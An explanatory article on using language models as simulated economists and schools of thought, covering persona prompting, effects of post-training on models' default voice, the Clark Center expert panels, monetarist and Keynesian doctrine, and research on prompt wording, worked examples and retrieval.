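# Language models that simulate the views of experts and schools of thought

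## Background: language models, schools of economics and surveys of economists

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question in their default manner or from a perspective the user assigns. A user can ask a model to answer as a voter of a certain age and region, a named economist, or an adherent of a school of thought, which is a tradition within a discipline whose members share theories, methods and typical policy views. Social scientists already use these simulated respondents in research. Using them for advice is a natural next step, since a model can produce the opinions of forty simulated economists in minutes and for very little money, but it is unclear whether those opinions resemble the ones real economists hold.

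Central bankers regularly face the question of whether to keep interest rates low to support growth when inflation is above 2 percent. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026) puts thirty questions of this sort to simulated respondents, including one almost identical to this. Suppose a user asks the same chatbot this question three times, changing only the text that comes before it. With no role assigned, the chatbot will probably reply that the answer depends on what is driving inflation, the state of the job market and what the public expects. Told to reply as a monetarist, it will probably answer no, because loose money causes inflation. Told to reply as a Keynesian, it will probably discuss unemployment first, and be more likely to favor keeping rates low if many people are out of work.

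A persona prompt is an instruction that describes who the model should answer as. It is the simplest form of conditioning, which means making a model answer from a given perspective through instructions, supplied texts or further training.

### How a prompt changes an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

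P(answer | prompt) = P(word 1 | prompt) × P(word 2 | prompt, word 1) × …

The probability of each token in the reply depends on the prompt, so a few words at the start ("You are a monetarist") can change the probabilities throughout the reply.

Models acquire these probabilities in pre-training, by learning to predict how books, news articles and forum threads continue. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that predicting a speech by Barack Obama well requires some model of Obama, and predicting a forum debate requires some model of the people in it. They call these learned characters personas. On their account, a persona prompt selects a character the model can already play. A model learns its monetarist character from essays by monetarists, but also from textbook summaries of monetarism and attacks on it.

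*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) shows how little context a language model needs to adopt a particular voice. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, which has had no training beyond pre-training. Without being told to play either part, the model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank, with free enterprise and limited government. After "The ACLU fights for", it wrote as "we", on behalf of the civil liberties organisation.

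### The assistant's default voice

Hardly anyone uses a base model directly. Developers first put it through post-training, a second phase in which they reward the replies they want from a helpful assistant, and this changes the model's voice. When Tam gave the same sentences to the post-trained version of Llama, it described the Heritage Foundation and the ACLU from the outside and listed their positions. The base model had argued for abortion access as a right, but the assistant version called the topic complex and set out arguments for and against. Tam also scored the internal state of both versions along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress. The standard deviation of the scores across the 84 prompts fell from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 in the assistant version. Tam derived that direction from the assistant version, so the base model's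 scores may not reliably measure partisanship, but the range of views in the written answers narrowed too.

Developers intend at least some of this. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits for which the company has rewarded its models since early 2024, including answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) sets objectivity as the default on contested topics. Both policies concern default behavior, and a model given a role can still express partisan views. Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to put each side's case in terms that side would accept, and Tam found that post-training had left the partisan structure inside Llama intact and only disconnected it from ordinary output.

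In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and compared each model's internal activity in each role with its activity when behaving normally. The generalist was among the roles closest to normal behavior in all three models, with the interpreter and the synthesizer close behind. The zealot was among the most distant in two of the three. This default is an awkward starting point for simulating a committed member of a school. Professional roles raise a subtler problem, because models told to act as a lawyer or a researcher would typically take on the job but still introduce themselves as language models.

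Post-training also narrows the range of answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) had models stand in for respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. A base model's answers were spread 1.22 times as widely as real people's. The first stage of general post-training cut that spread by about half and improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on records of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average loss was small (0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions), though in one family, Alibaba's Qwen, it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over recent generations. The experiments included lexical puzzles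 and gambling tasks, which are quite different from questions about monetary policy, so this second result bears on simulated economists only indirectly.

Language models can present arguments on both sides when a question is open-ended, but not when a survey makes them choose between "agree" and "disagree". Tam suggests that this explains why other researchers, using forced-choice political tests, have found a lean to the left in models whose free text sounds neutral.

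Every model also has a training cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. The Llama model that Tam used dates from 2024 and has no information about Donald Trump's second term. A user can supply later news in the prompt or let the model search for it. Making a model answer as if from an earlier date is harder. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) had a model play forecasters in past rounds of a European survey and told it that the date was 16 January 2013. Such an instruction may change how the model writes, but it does not delete what the model learned about later years.

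### Monetarists, Keynesians, saltwater and freshwater

Monetarism is the school of Milton Friedman, who taught at the University of Chicago. It starts from an accounting identity, M × V = P × Y, in which the stock of money (M) times the number of times each dollar changes hands in a year (V) equals the price level (P) times the quantity of goods and services sold (Y). If V is fairly stable, and Y depends in the long run on workers, machines and technology, then money that grows faster than output must raise prices. Monetarists concluded that persistent inflation comes from excessive money growth. Because monetary policy works with long and unpredictable delays, they also wanted central banks to expand the money supply at a steady rate rather than try to smooth out each boom and slump.

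Keynesianism goes back to John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936 and starts from demand, the total spending of households, firms and government. Wages and prices adjust slowly, so when spending falls, firms cut output and jobs before they cut prices, and the economy can stay depressed for years. Keynesians think governments should then spend more or tax less, and central banks should lower interest rates. They attribute inflation to demand that exceeds what the economy can produce, or to jumps in costs such as the price of oil. In their view, money matters mainly through its effect on interest rates and spending.

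These are textbook versions, and few working economists would accept either label without qualification. The link between money and spending became erratic in the 1980s, and central banks dropped their money-growth targets. The "New Keynesian" models that many central banks now use incorporate much of what Friedman argued.

American economists are also labelled "freshwater" or "saltwater". Freshwater departments, such as Chicago and Rochester, are near the Great Lakes, and saltwater ones, such as Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, are near the coasts. From the 1970s, freshwater economists built theories in which markets clear and people anticipate policy, which leaves government little useful to do. Saltwater economists saw frequent market failures that good policy could correct. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) describe the divide as partly matching the one between conservatives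 and liberals. They count Stanford and UCLA in the conservative camp, although both are a short drive from the Pacific, so the labels describe an outlook more than a location. Freshwater economists are also distinct from monetarists, because they owed much to Friedman but came to disagree with him on how, and even whether, monetary policy affects output.

### The Clark Center panels

Researchers need a record of what real economists think to check whether a simulated economist resembles them. They most often use the Clark Center Forum, formerly the IGM Economic Experts Panel, at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Each of its panels is a fixed group of experts who all answer the same questions. Chicago Booth set up the American panel in 2011 and later added a European one, which began with 50 economists from 27 universities and business schools. A third panel covers finance.

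Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes all the members as senior faculty at elite research universities. According to the American panel's launch text, reproduced on the blog Adam Smith, Esq., the panel would include Democrats, Republicans and independents, older and younger scholars, and a spread of fields. The text also contains the argument that about forty opinions are enough to reflect a wider population if the sample is representative. The original members came from eight institutions, so that population is the top of the academic profession. The panel does not include economists at banks, in ministries or at ordinary universities.

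Panelists receive short statements by email and may consult whatever they like before replying. A recent statement on the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* was that a four-year freeze on New York's stabilised rents would substantially deter private investment in housing. Panelists answer on a five-point scale (strongly agree, agree, uncertain, disagree, strongly disagree) or reply "no opinion". According to the launch text, "uncertain" is for an economist who knows the subject and finds the evidence ambiguous, and "no opinion" is for one who does not feel qualified. Since September 2022 the organisers have used only two words for the size of an effect: "measurable" when its direction is clear, and "substantial" when it is large enough to matter for the behaviour in question.

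Each panelist also rates their own confidence from 1 to 10. The Clark Center's *Methodology* explains how this enters the published results. The unweighted chart gives percentages of the whole panel, including members who did not reply. The weighted chart leaves those members out and counts each answer in proportion to its confidence:

weighted share of an answer = sum of the confidence of those who chose it ÷ sum of the confidence of all who responded

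If two panelists agree with a confidence of 8 each and two disagree with a confidence of 2 each, weighting the answers by confidence turns an even split into 80 to 20. The choice between the weighted and unweighted charts can therefore change what counts as the panel's view, and so the score a simulation gets for matching it.

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) collected 534 polls from the archive, up to January 2026, and kept 885 questions with 45,983 individual responses from 179 eminent economists to compare with language models' answers. Of the economists' responses, 46 percent agreed or strongly agreed with the statement, 15 percent disagreed or strongly disagreed, 21 percent were "uncertain" and 18 percent expressed no opinion. Their mean confidence was only 5.78 out of 10.

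The economists surveyed do not divide neatly into camps. Gordon and Dahl examined the American panel's first 80 questions, up to October 2012, and found that only 6 percent of responses contradicted the side that the panel as a whole took. The panel came close to full agreement on questions with a large academic literature. Members differed on questions with little literature, but two economists from the same department, or with doctorates from the same university, were no more likely to agree than any other pair. Members who had worked in Washington for the same party agreed somewhat more. Eighty questions from about the first year of one elite panel cannot settle the matter, and Gürdal and Torul cite later research that identifies ideology and institutional affiliation as sources of disagreement among experts. Still, a model that answered every question along school lines would reproduce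 a division that Gordon and Dahl looked for and did not find.

Surveys of professional forecasters collect numerical predictions instead. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs an American survey that has polled forecasters every quarter since 1968, according to Briefs (2026). The European Central Bank's survey collects predictions of euro-area inflation, core inflation (which leaves out volatile prices such as energy), growth and unemployment at several horizons. Researchers can later check these predictions against what happened.

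### The first simulated respondents

The idea of having a language model answer surveys in place of people is only a few years old. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short first-person life stories based on real participants in American election surveys, and compared its answers with the participants' own. They used this method, which they called "silicon sampling", to test whether the simulated answers varied across age, racial and party groups in the same way as the real ones.

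The economist John Horton circulated the first draft of a paper on "Homo silicus" in 2023. The name plays on *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. The current version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026), reruns a 1986 survey that asked about a hardware store raising the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82 percent of the original respondents thought this unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of six political identities, from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", varied the new price from $16 to $100, and collected 100 answers for each combination. As most people would expect, the simulated socialists condemned the increases, the simulated libertarians objected far less, and bigger increases generally drew more disapproval. But in about half of the combinations all 100 answers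 were identical, which would be strange among 100 real socialists.

Horton and colleagues compare such simulations to economic theory, as a low-effort way to explore what might be true before someone checks. They do not treat the simulations as a substitute for asking people.

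## What is being simulated: a doctrine, a group's opinions or one person's answers

The instruction "answer as a monetarist" could be a request for what monetarist writings imply, how opinion is spread among living monetarists, or what a particular monetarist such as Milton Friedman would say. "You are a socialist" is just as vague. The identical answers that Horton and colleagues got from their simulated respondents are a failure if the aim is to match real socialists, but not if the user only wanted to know what socialist doctrine implies about the price of snow shovels.

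### Three targets and who could check them

The target of a simulation is what it should match. If the target is a written doctrine, a reply is right when it follows from the doctrine's claims by the doctrine's own reasoning. Anyone who knows the texts can check a reply by asking which passage or step of argument supports it. For monetarism, for example, the best judges are probably historians of economics, and the simulation can be right even if no living monetarist agrees with it.

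A group's opinions on a question are the percentages of its members who agree, disagree or are unsure. A single simulated reply cannot show these percentages, so the user has to collect many replies and compare their distribution with a survey. Someone also has to decide who belongs to the group, which is hard for a school of thought.

When a model simulates one person, the right answer is whatever that person would say if asked. A living economist can check the model's answers directly. Milton Friedman died in 2006, so researchers can only compare a simulated Friedman's answers with what he wrote or said, much of which may have been in the model's training data.

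A simulation can be faithful to a view that is false. Even if money growth turned out to have little to do with recent inflation, the faithful answer from a simulated monetarist would still be that money growth caused it.

### Did money growth cause the inflation of 2021–22?

Under monetarist doctrine, the answer is plainly yes. "Inflation has a single cause: excessive money supply growth," according to the Reg Murphy Center, an economic research centre at a college in Georgia. By its figures, the American money supply grew by an average of 6.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2019, and then by 40.4 percent between February 2020 and February 2022. The monetarist paper *Inflation the next threat*, published in June 2020 by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, had already predicted an inflationary boom and suggested that American inflation might reach double digits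 within two or three years.

The doctrine needs one more step, however. In growth rates, the quantity equation becomes approximately:

money growth + velocity growth = inflation + output growth

Total spending in the United States rose by far less than 40 percent over those two years, so velocity must have fallen. AIER, an American free-market research institute, takes changes in velocity into account. It considers monetary policy too loose if the central bank creates money too quickly, or if it fails to slow money creation when velocity rises. This version of the doctrine is more careful but also harder to refute, since a change in velocity can explain away almost any mismatch between money and prices.

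It is much harder to establish what living monetarists think, because there seems to be no poll of them on the question. The nearest thing is a survey of members of the American Economic Association, the main professional body for economists in the United States. In *Consensus among economists 2020*, Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez (2021) asked about 1,400 members whether inflation is caused primarily by too much growth in the money supply. Of those who answered, 34 percent agreed, 37 percent agreed with provisos and 29 percent disagreed. The survey covered economists in general, and it was done before most of the inflation had happened, between December 2020 and April 2021 according to a poster by Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez.

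The Kent A. Clark Center asked its American panel about the rival explanation, that disruptions to global supply chains were the main driver of the past year's inflation. 14 percent agreed, 38 percent disagreed and 42 percent were uncertain. The 38 percent can't be counted as monetarists, because panelists' comments also mentioned government spending and labor shortages. Robert Shimer of Chicago commented that supply disruptions should change relative prices, not the overall price level. A monetarist would make the same argument, but the poll did not record whether Shimer is one.

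Economists who start from monetarist ideas also reach different conclusions. Barro (2022) started from Friedman's dictum that inflation is "always and everywhere a monetary phenomenon" but concluded that fiscal policy may have mattered more this time. Barro's reason was that the Federal Reserve had also responded aggressively to the Great Recession, and inflation had barely moved for a decade. *How Much Did Macroeconomic Policy Matter?* (Beckworth and Horan, 2025) attributes most of the inflation to aggregate demand, which depends on the velocity of money as well as its quantity. An economist's answer also doesn't reveal their school. In *Why Economists Disagree on Whether Inflation Was a Supply or Demand Problem* (Bourne, 2022), Larry Summers and John Cochrane both blame excessive stimulus, although Summers is usually classed as a Keynesian and Cochrane spent much of his career at Chicago.

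### Friedman's later views, and why a target needs a date

Friedman did not live to comment on 2021–22, and his late writings are an awkward guide to what he would have thought because he had moved away from textbook monetarism. "The use of quantity of money as a target has not been a success," he told the Financial Times, in an interview that the blog Hayek Center quoted on 10 June 2003. According to the Mises Institute's *Friedman changes his mind*, he added that he was not sure he would still push the idea as hard as he once had.

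Friedman doubted a policy recommendation here but kept the theory behind it. Two months later, in *The Fed's Thermostat* (The Wall Street Journal, 2003), he still used the quantity equation to explain the Federal Reserve's problem. He thought the Fed had acquired a working thermostat around 1985. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days and less on warm ones, so the indoor temperature hardly changes. A plot of fuel against indoor temperature would show almost no relation, even though the fuel heats the house. Friedman's late essay *Reflections on monetary history* applies the same logic to money. A central bank that keeps prices stable must offset each change in velocity with an opposite change in money, and its success changes the short-term relation between money and income that economists observe.

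Friedman also gave a little ground on rules. In *Alan Greenspan's Legacy*, written when Greenspan retired from the Fed in 2006, he recalls having long favored strict rules for the creation of money. Greenspan's record had persuaded him that discretion was right, but only in Greenspan's "own case".

If a user asks whether central banks should expand the money supply at a fixed rate, the textbook monetarist would say yes, and so would Friedman in 1970. By 2006, Friedman would have been much less sure. Had he lived to see the inflation of 2021–22, he might well have said that the Fed had lost its thermostat. That is a reasonable guess from what he wrote, and a simulation should present it as a guess.

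A simulation of a group's opinions also needs a date, because those opinions can change. In 2011, 42 percent of the economists who answered the association's survey agreed without provisos that inflation comes primarily from money growth, compared with 34 percent a decade later. Some of that fall may be due to a difference in who replied, since Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez ran the later survey online and earlier ones had gone out by post. Even a doctrine changes as its adherents revise it. Monetarists revised theirs when velocity became erratic, so a usable target for simulation has to include a date, as in "monetarism as of 1975."

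### How a school differs from a demographic group

Members of a school of thought are harder to identify than members of a demographic group. A researcher who wants the opinions of women over sixty in Ohio can check each respondent's sex, age and residence. To survey monetarists, the researcher could select economists by what they call themselves, whom they write papers with, or what they believe about money, and each rule would produce a different group with different opinions.

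Identifying a school's members by their beliefs can easily make a survey of their opinions circular. If a monetarist is anyone who thinks that money growth causes inflation, then 100 percent of monetarists will think so, and the result only reflects the researcher's definition. Researchers may still want to use beliefs, because a school's arguments are a large part of what defines it.

Members of a school can also disown a position, and doing so can end their membership. Changing an opinion doesn't remove anyone from a demographic group such as women over sixty. An economist who stopped believing that money matters for inflation would at some point stop being a monetarist, but it is unclear when. Friedman's doubts about targets led him to drop a policy that many people would put in the definition of monetarism, yet hardly anyone would say that he had left the school.

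Schools of thought are easier to simulate than demographic groups in one respect, because someone can apply a school's arguments to a new question. A demographic group has no shared premises to reason from, so the only way to learn its view is to ask its members. Because a school's arguments are part of its position, a simulated monetarist who reaches the right conclusion for Keynesian reasons misrepresents monetarism.

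### Do economists divide into schools?

All this matters more because economists do not seem to sort themselves into camps. Gordon and Dahl looked for camps among the elite American panelists using several clustering methods, which search for groups of people whose answers resemble each other. They found only three or four individuals who stood apart from the rest and from one another. They also took the questions most likely to divide free-market economists from others and marked which answer fitted "Chicago price theory". If there were two camps, some panelists would have consistently given the Chicago answer and others would have consistently rejected it. Instead, the pattern was consistent with every panelist having the same chance of giving each answer (p = 0.70).

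One reply, Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, cites a different survey, in which only 49.3 percent of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage. On many of the survey's seventeen questions, economists who voted Democratic and those who voted Republican gave quite different answers on average.

A more damaging reply, *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession* (Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy, 2016), uses the same panel to argue that clustering was the wrong tool. Clustering methods look for gaps between groups, and there are no gaps when people are spread along a scale with many in the middle. The paper instead uses principal components analysis, which finds the scale along which people's answers differ most. That scale ran from support for government intervention to support for free markets. Panelists who thought the 2009 stimulus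 beneficial, for example, tended to favor a higher minimum wage and to doubt the value of school vouchers. The scale explained only 10–12 percent of the variation in answers, but none of 1,000 trials testing what chance alone would produce matched it.

Faculty at saltwater departments leaned more towards intervention than faculty at freshwater ones, but where panelists had earned their doctorates made no detectable difference. Van Gunten and colleagues call the profession aligned but not polarized. Their findings convincingly correct the claim that there was no ideological divide at all, but don't support the older view that economists split into two camps. The panel's questions may also understate disagreement. On 30 percent of them, no respondent opposed the most common view, and some, such as whether the gold standard is a bad idea, were hardly controversial among mainstream economists.

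Broader surveys suggest a stronger divide, but not between monetarists and Keynesians. Van Gunten's *Mapping Economists' Belief Spaces Using Survey Data* analysed 33 propositions that members of the American Economic Association had judged in both 2000 and 2011. A similar scale from intervention to free markets explained about a third of the variation. Van Gunten then looked for a second scale built around ten propositions on which Keynesians and their opponents ought to differ, including the one about money and inflation, but found little or no sign of one. The 2011 answers contained a loose cluster of beliefs about whether the economy corrects itself, but it was much less evident in 2000.

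Labels that economists choose for themselves may predict their opinions better. Among Italian economists, the school they said they belonged to predicted their policy opinions, even after accounting for political orientation, though a simple split between mainstream and heterodox economists explained little. For American economists, at least, a simulated panel with one monetarist and one Keynesian represents two bodies of writing rather than the profession.

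### Hard cases

Milton Friedman did not live to see the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero and begin buying bonds on a vast scale in 2008. In The Money Illusion's *What would Milton Friedman have thought of market monetarism?*, Scott Sumner, an economist who belongs to the newer school named in the title, concludes that Friedman would have blamed the slump on money that was too tight. The best evidence is that Friedman had said the same of Japan, where interest rates were also near zero. Sumner also argues that Friedman, having praised Greenspan, had no other way left to defend capitalism, but this is speculation about motives. The conclusion also matches Sumner's own view, which is a small reason to doubt it.

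Allan Meltzer, a leading monetarist of the older kind, drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. *Inflation paranoia and the return of the new consensus in macroeconomics* (Vernengo, 2023) quotes his 2009 warning that the growth in bank reserves would "surely bring on severe inflation if allowed to remain". No severe inflation came for more than a decade. Sumner and Meltzer disagreed about whether banks with more reserves lend more and so create more money, which older monetarist texts could largely take for granted. After 2008, banks held on to enormous reserves instead. A faithful extrapolation of the doctrine would present both positions and state which fact decides between them, rather than pick one and call it "the monetarist view".

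A school may also have very few living members. If only eight are left, one of them changing their mind shifts the result by 12.5 percentage points. In that case, it makes more sense to simulate the doctrine or ask the members directly.

Many economists fit no school. In the 2011 survey, Van Gunten found that about 62 percent of respondents held only loosely related beliefs, so their view on one issue was little help in predicting their view on another. A simulation of such an economist has to target the individual, and a school's label in the prompt will probably make the simulation worse.

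Some labels are used mostly by opponents. Van Gunten and colleagues note that sociologists and political scientists tend to stress the "neoliberal" orientation of economics, but few economists describe themselves that way. A model told to answer as a neoliberal has few self-described neoliberals to match and draws mainly on critics' descriptions, so it risks misrepresenting the view. It would do better to ask which people or texts the user has in mind.

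In some of these cases the faithful reply is that there is no determinate answer. This is different from "uncertain", which can be a person's actual answer. Central Banking's *Stress-testing the monetary regime* recounts that when the journal asked Friedman, at ninety, for his verdict on independent central banks with inflation targets, he replied that it was too early to tell. A simulated Friedman of that date who gave a confident verdict would be wrong. A doctrine has no determinate answer when its premises support conflicting answers or depend on a fact that nobody has supplied. A person has none when nothing they said or wrote bears on the question. A group has none when it lacks a membership rule, but if the group is merely divided, the division is its answer.

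Assistants hedge on contested topics by default, so users should accept "no determinate answer" only when the model identifies the premise, fact or record that is missing. For example, monetarist doctrine implies fairly clearly that money growth helped cause the inflation of 2021–22, so a simulated monetarist who replies that the question is complicated has reverted to the assistant's default hedging.

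## How a model is made to speak for a school or an expert

A user has to give the model more information to keep a simulated monetarist from hedging as the assistant usually does. The simplest way is a label, such as "you are a monetarist". A longer prompt can describe a person, show how that person answered earlier questions, or include passages from an expert's own texts. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a body of writing or on survey results. A prompt affects one conversation, whereas fine-tuning changes the model and so affects every reply.

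Suppose the user again wants a monetarist's answer on whether a central bank should keep interest rates low to support growth when inflation is above 2 percent.

### Labels

Giving a model a label such as "monetarist" requires no data, but it works only if the model already links that label to an answer. For a question about interest rates, the model probably does, because textbooks repeat the monetarist case against loose money. For a question that textbooks rarely cover, such as what a central bank should do with the reserves it created after 2008, the model has to draw its answer from another source.

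Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, measured how much assigning a model a political position changes its answers. They wrote 200 yes-or-no questions, half on economic freedom and half on personal freedom, and instructed models to answer from a left-wing or a right-wing position. Most of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gave nearly the same answers either way, and the few shifts were often inconsistent in direction. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Gemma 2 2B did change their answers. Gemma 2 2B is one of Google's smallest models, which suggests that size doesn't explain the difference. Adding nine positions to the instructions, on topics such as gun control and climate change, made little further difference.

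A label can make a model's predictions worse. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers into one test. A model scores 100 if it predicts exactly what percentage of people chose each option, and 0 if it does no better than giving every option the same probability. All five model versions compared were worse at predicting a specified group than the whole population on the same question. The average loss was about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 5 for groups defined by politics and 1 for men or women. The political result is probably more relevant to a school of economics than the gender result, because a school is more like an ideology. Hu and colleagues picked questions on which groups differ most, so these losses are probably near the upper limit.

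### Describing a person

The prompt can also give the biography of a real or invented person instead of naming a school. For example, it might describe an economist at a Midwestern university who wrote a thesis on the demand for money and once worked at a regional Federal Reserve bank. The model then has to infer the economist's views on interest rates from this background.

In *Prompting for Policy*, Giulia Iadisernia and Carolina Camassa of the Bank of Italy tested whether such descriptions help a model forecast the economy. They searched PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million short descriptions of experts, for terms related to monetary policy. Removing near-duplicates and descriptions that named real people left about 43,000. They then used GPT-4o mini to assess whether each description dealt with the euro area, engaged seriously with monetary policy and was neutral, and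 2,368 met all three criteria.

Iadisernia and Camassa then had GPT-4o answer the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters as each of these people, in all 50 quarterly rounds from the start of 2013 to the spring of 2025. That produced 118,400 sets of forecasts. Each prompt contained the date of the round, the description, the central bank's latest press release and recent economic data. For every round, they compared the median of the simulated forecasts with the median of the human panel's forecasts. The table gives the average errors in percentage points, with the model's first and the human panel's second.

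| | Current year, 2013–23 | Next year, 2013–23 | Current year, 2024–25 | Next year, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.01 | 0.13 / 0.19 |
| Core inflation | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| GDP growth | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.17 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Unemployment | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.02 |

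The widest gap was in forecasts of growth two years ahead, where the model's average error up to 2023 was 0.60 and the human panel's was 0.90. Some of GPT-4o's accuracy in those years may come from outcomes in its training data. The outcomes for 2024 and 2025 came after its training cutoff, and it still did about as well as the human panel. But six rounds are too few to show which of the two is better.

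To test what the descriptions contributed, Iadisernia and Camassa generated another 100 forecasts for each round without them. The average error with and without descriptions differed by 0.01 percentage points, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.31). The descriptions also produced almost no disagreement among the simulated experts. In a typical round, forecasts for next year's inflation had a standard deviation of 0.04 points among the 2,368 simulated experts and 0.24 among the real ones.

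Personas may still matter despite this result. The neutrality check had removed anyone described as "skeptical of" or "a critic of" something, so it would have excluded a committed monetarist from the panel. The test also measured only accuracy, so a description that made a forecast less accurate but closer to what that kind of economist would predict would have counted as a failure.

Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, found a small benefit from giving the model biographical details. They used the American survey and described its real participants, whose names the Philadelphia Fed publishes, by their education, employers and job titles. Leaving these details out raised the error of the growth forecasts by 4 to 15 percent, and leaving out current economic data raised it by 8 to 37 percent. The model relied mostly on the human panel's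 earlier forecasts, since leaving out the medians from previous rounds raised the error by 53 to 757 percent.

Hansen and colleagues also report, in a summary on Horton's website, that their simulated panel reproduced the spread of the human forecasts, which the European simulation did not. One possible reason is that real forecasters' careers differ more than descriptions that all passed the same filter.

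### The wording of the prompt

A prompt can describe the same person in many ways. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine wordings on five open models. Some prompts told the model "You are a Hispanic woman", some asked it to think of a Hispanic woman, and some gave her details as answers in an interview. They also differed in whether they stated race and gender in plain words, listed them as labelled categories, or only implied them through a title and surname.

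The wording of the prompt strongly affected how the models wrote. When an English prompt asked OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8 percent of the self-descriptions it wrote were in another language. None were when the prompt gave the same details in an interview. Across all five models, interviews and surnames also led to fewer words that marked the person as a member of a group, such as "heritage" or "resilience".

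The models' opinions changed much less. Lutz and colleagues had them answer 100 survey questions and measured how far their answers were from those of the real groups. For the best model, the average distance was 0.12 when an interview stated the person's race and gender, and 0.14 with every other wording. Random answers scored 0.25. An interview is therefore an easy improvement, and a user could introduce an economist's school and career in the same way. But the comparison covered only race and gender, so the gain may not carry over to schools of economics.

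### Identities that a model stores but barely uses

Wording matters little if the model hardly uses the identity in the first place. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, examined this in Mistral-7B, a small open model, with questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Each prompt gave the respondent two traits, such as an age group and a party. Robbani then replaced the whole identity, A, with another, B, and measured how much closer the model's answers came to those that group B had really given:

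shift = D(answers as A, real answers of B) − D(answers as B, real answers of B)

D is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one set of answers into another. Replacing the entire identity shifted the answers by about 0.004 on average, less than 2 percent of the model's total error of about 0.37. On one question, real people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but swapping the persona moved the model's answer by 1.7 points. In a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, the average shift was 3.9 percent of the error. The effect was about ten times as large for education and income as for religion and party.

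Yet the model did contain information about these groups. Robbani examined its attention heads, small components that carry information from one word to another, and found one in which groups that answer surveys alike had similar representations. A simple formula that predicted opinions from that head's activity came 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did.

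The evidence is too weak to show that the model contains information about what groups think that its answers leave out. The formula was almost useless for predicting which groups would agree most with a particular statement. Averaging other groups' real answers to the same question gave better predictions, even though it used no information about the group concerned. Someone who wants to know what monetarists think about one specific question needs the group-level detail that the formula failed to predict.

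Robbani's result is also limited to one way of asking, which uses the probabilities that the model assigned to answer letters. These can differ from what a model writes in free text. Larger models can respond strongly to an identity, at least a political one. When Horton and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate socialists and libertarians, the two groups gave very different answers about the price of snow shovels.

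### Worked examples

A prompt can also show the model how the expert or school has answered other questions. A prompt for a monetarist might pair "Should the money supply grow at a steady rate?" with yes and "Should the central bank try to smooth out every slump?" with no, before a question about low interest rates. The user can take real answers from the archive for an economist on one of the Clark Center's panels, but someone who knows the texts has to write the answers for a doctrine.

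Bianchi and colleagues tried this with the same nine political topics. They put four questions in the prompt, each with a left-wing or a right-wing answer. They phrased some so that the answer was yes and others so that it was no, to keep a model from learning to say yes every time. The examples substantially shifted the answers of models that labels had barely affected, mainly on economic questions, and the shift grew steadily as the number of examples rose from one to nine. Some of the difference between labels and examples may come from their placement, since the labels went into the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and the examples went into the user's message.

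They then reversed the test questions, so that a yes now meant less freedom instead of more. A model that had adopted a view should have switched its answers, but most of the models moved the wrong way. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that similar questionnaires had leaked into the training data. A simpler explanation would be that the examples made these models more or less inclined to say yes, whatever the question.

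The final test mixed original and reversed questions in six languages. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano adapted to the examples in every language. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 adapted much less, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed in English. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that newer frontier models adapt reliably, but in this test the evidence for that comes from two small models in the same family.

### Retrieving the expert's own texts

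With retrieval, software searches an expert's writings for passages related to the question and puts them in the prompt. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* does this for 17 of the 19 members of the committee that sets American interest rates. Hayden Helm and Andrew Dassori collected 883 speeches, testimonies and transcripts. A language model reduced them to 24,333 one-sentence statements of position, and a second model turned each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, the software gives GPT-4o mini a short biography and the statements whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

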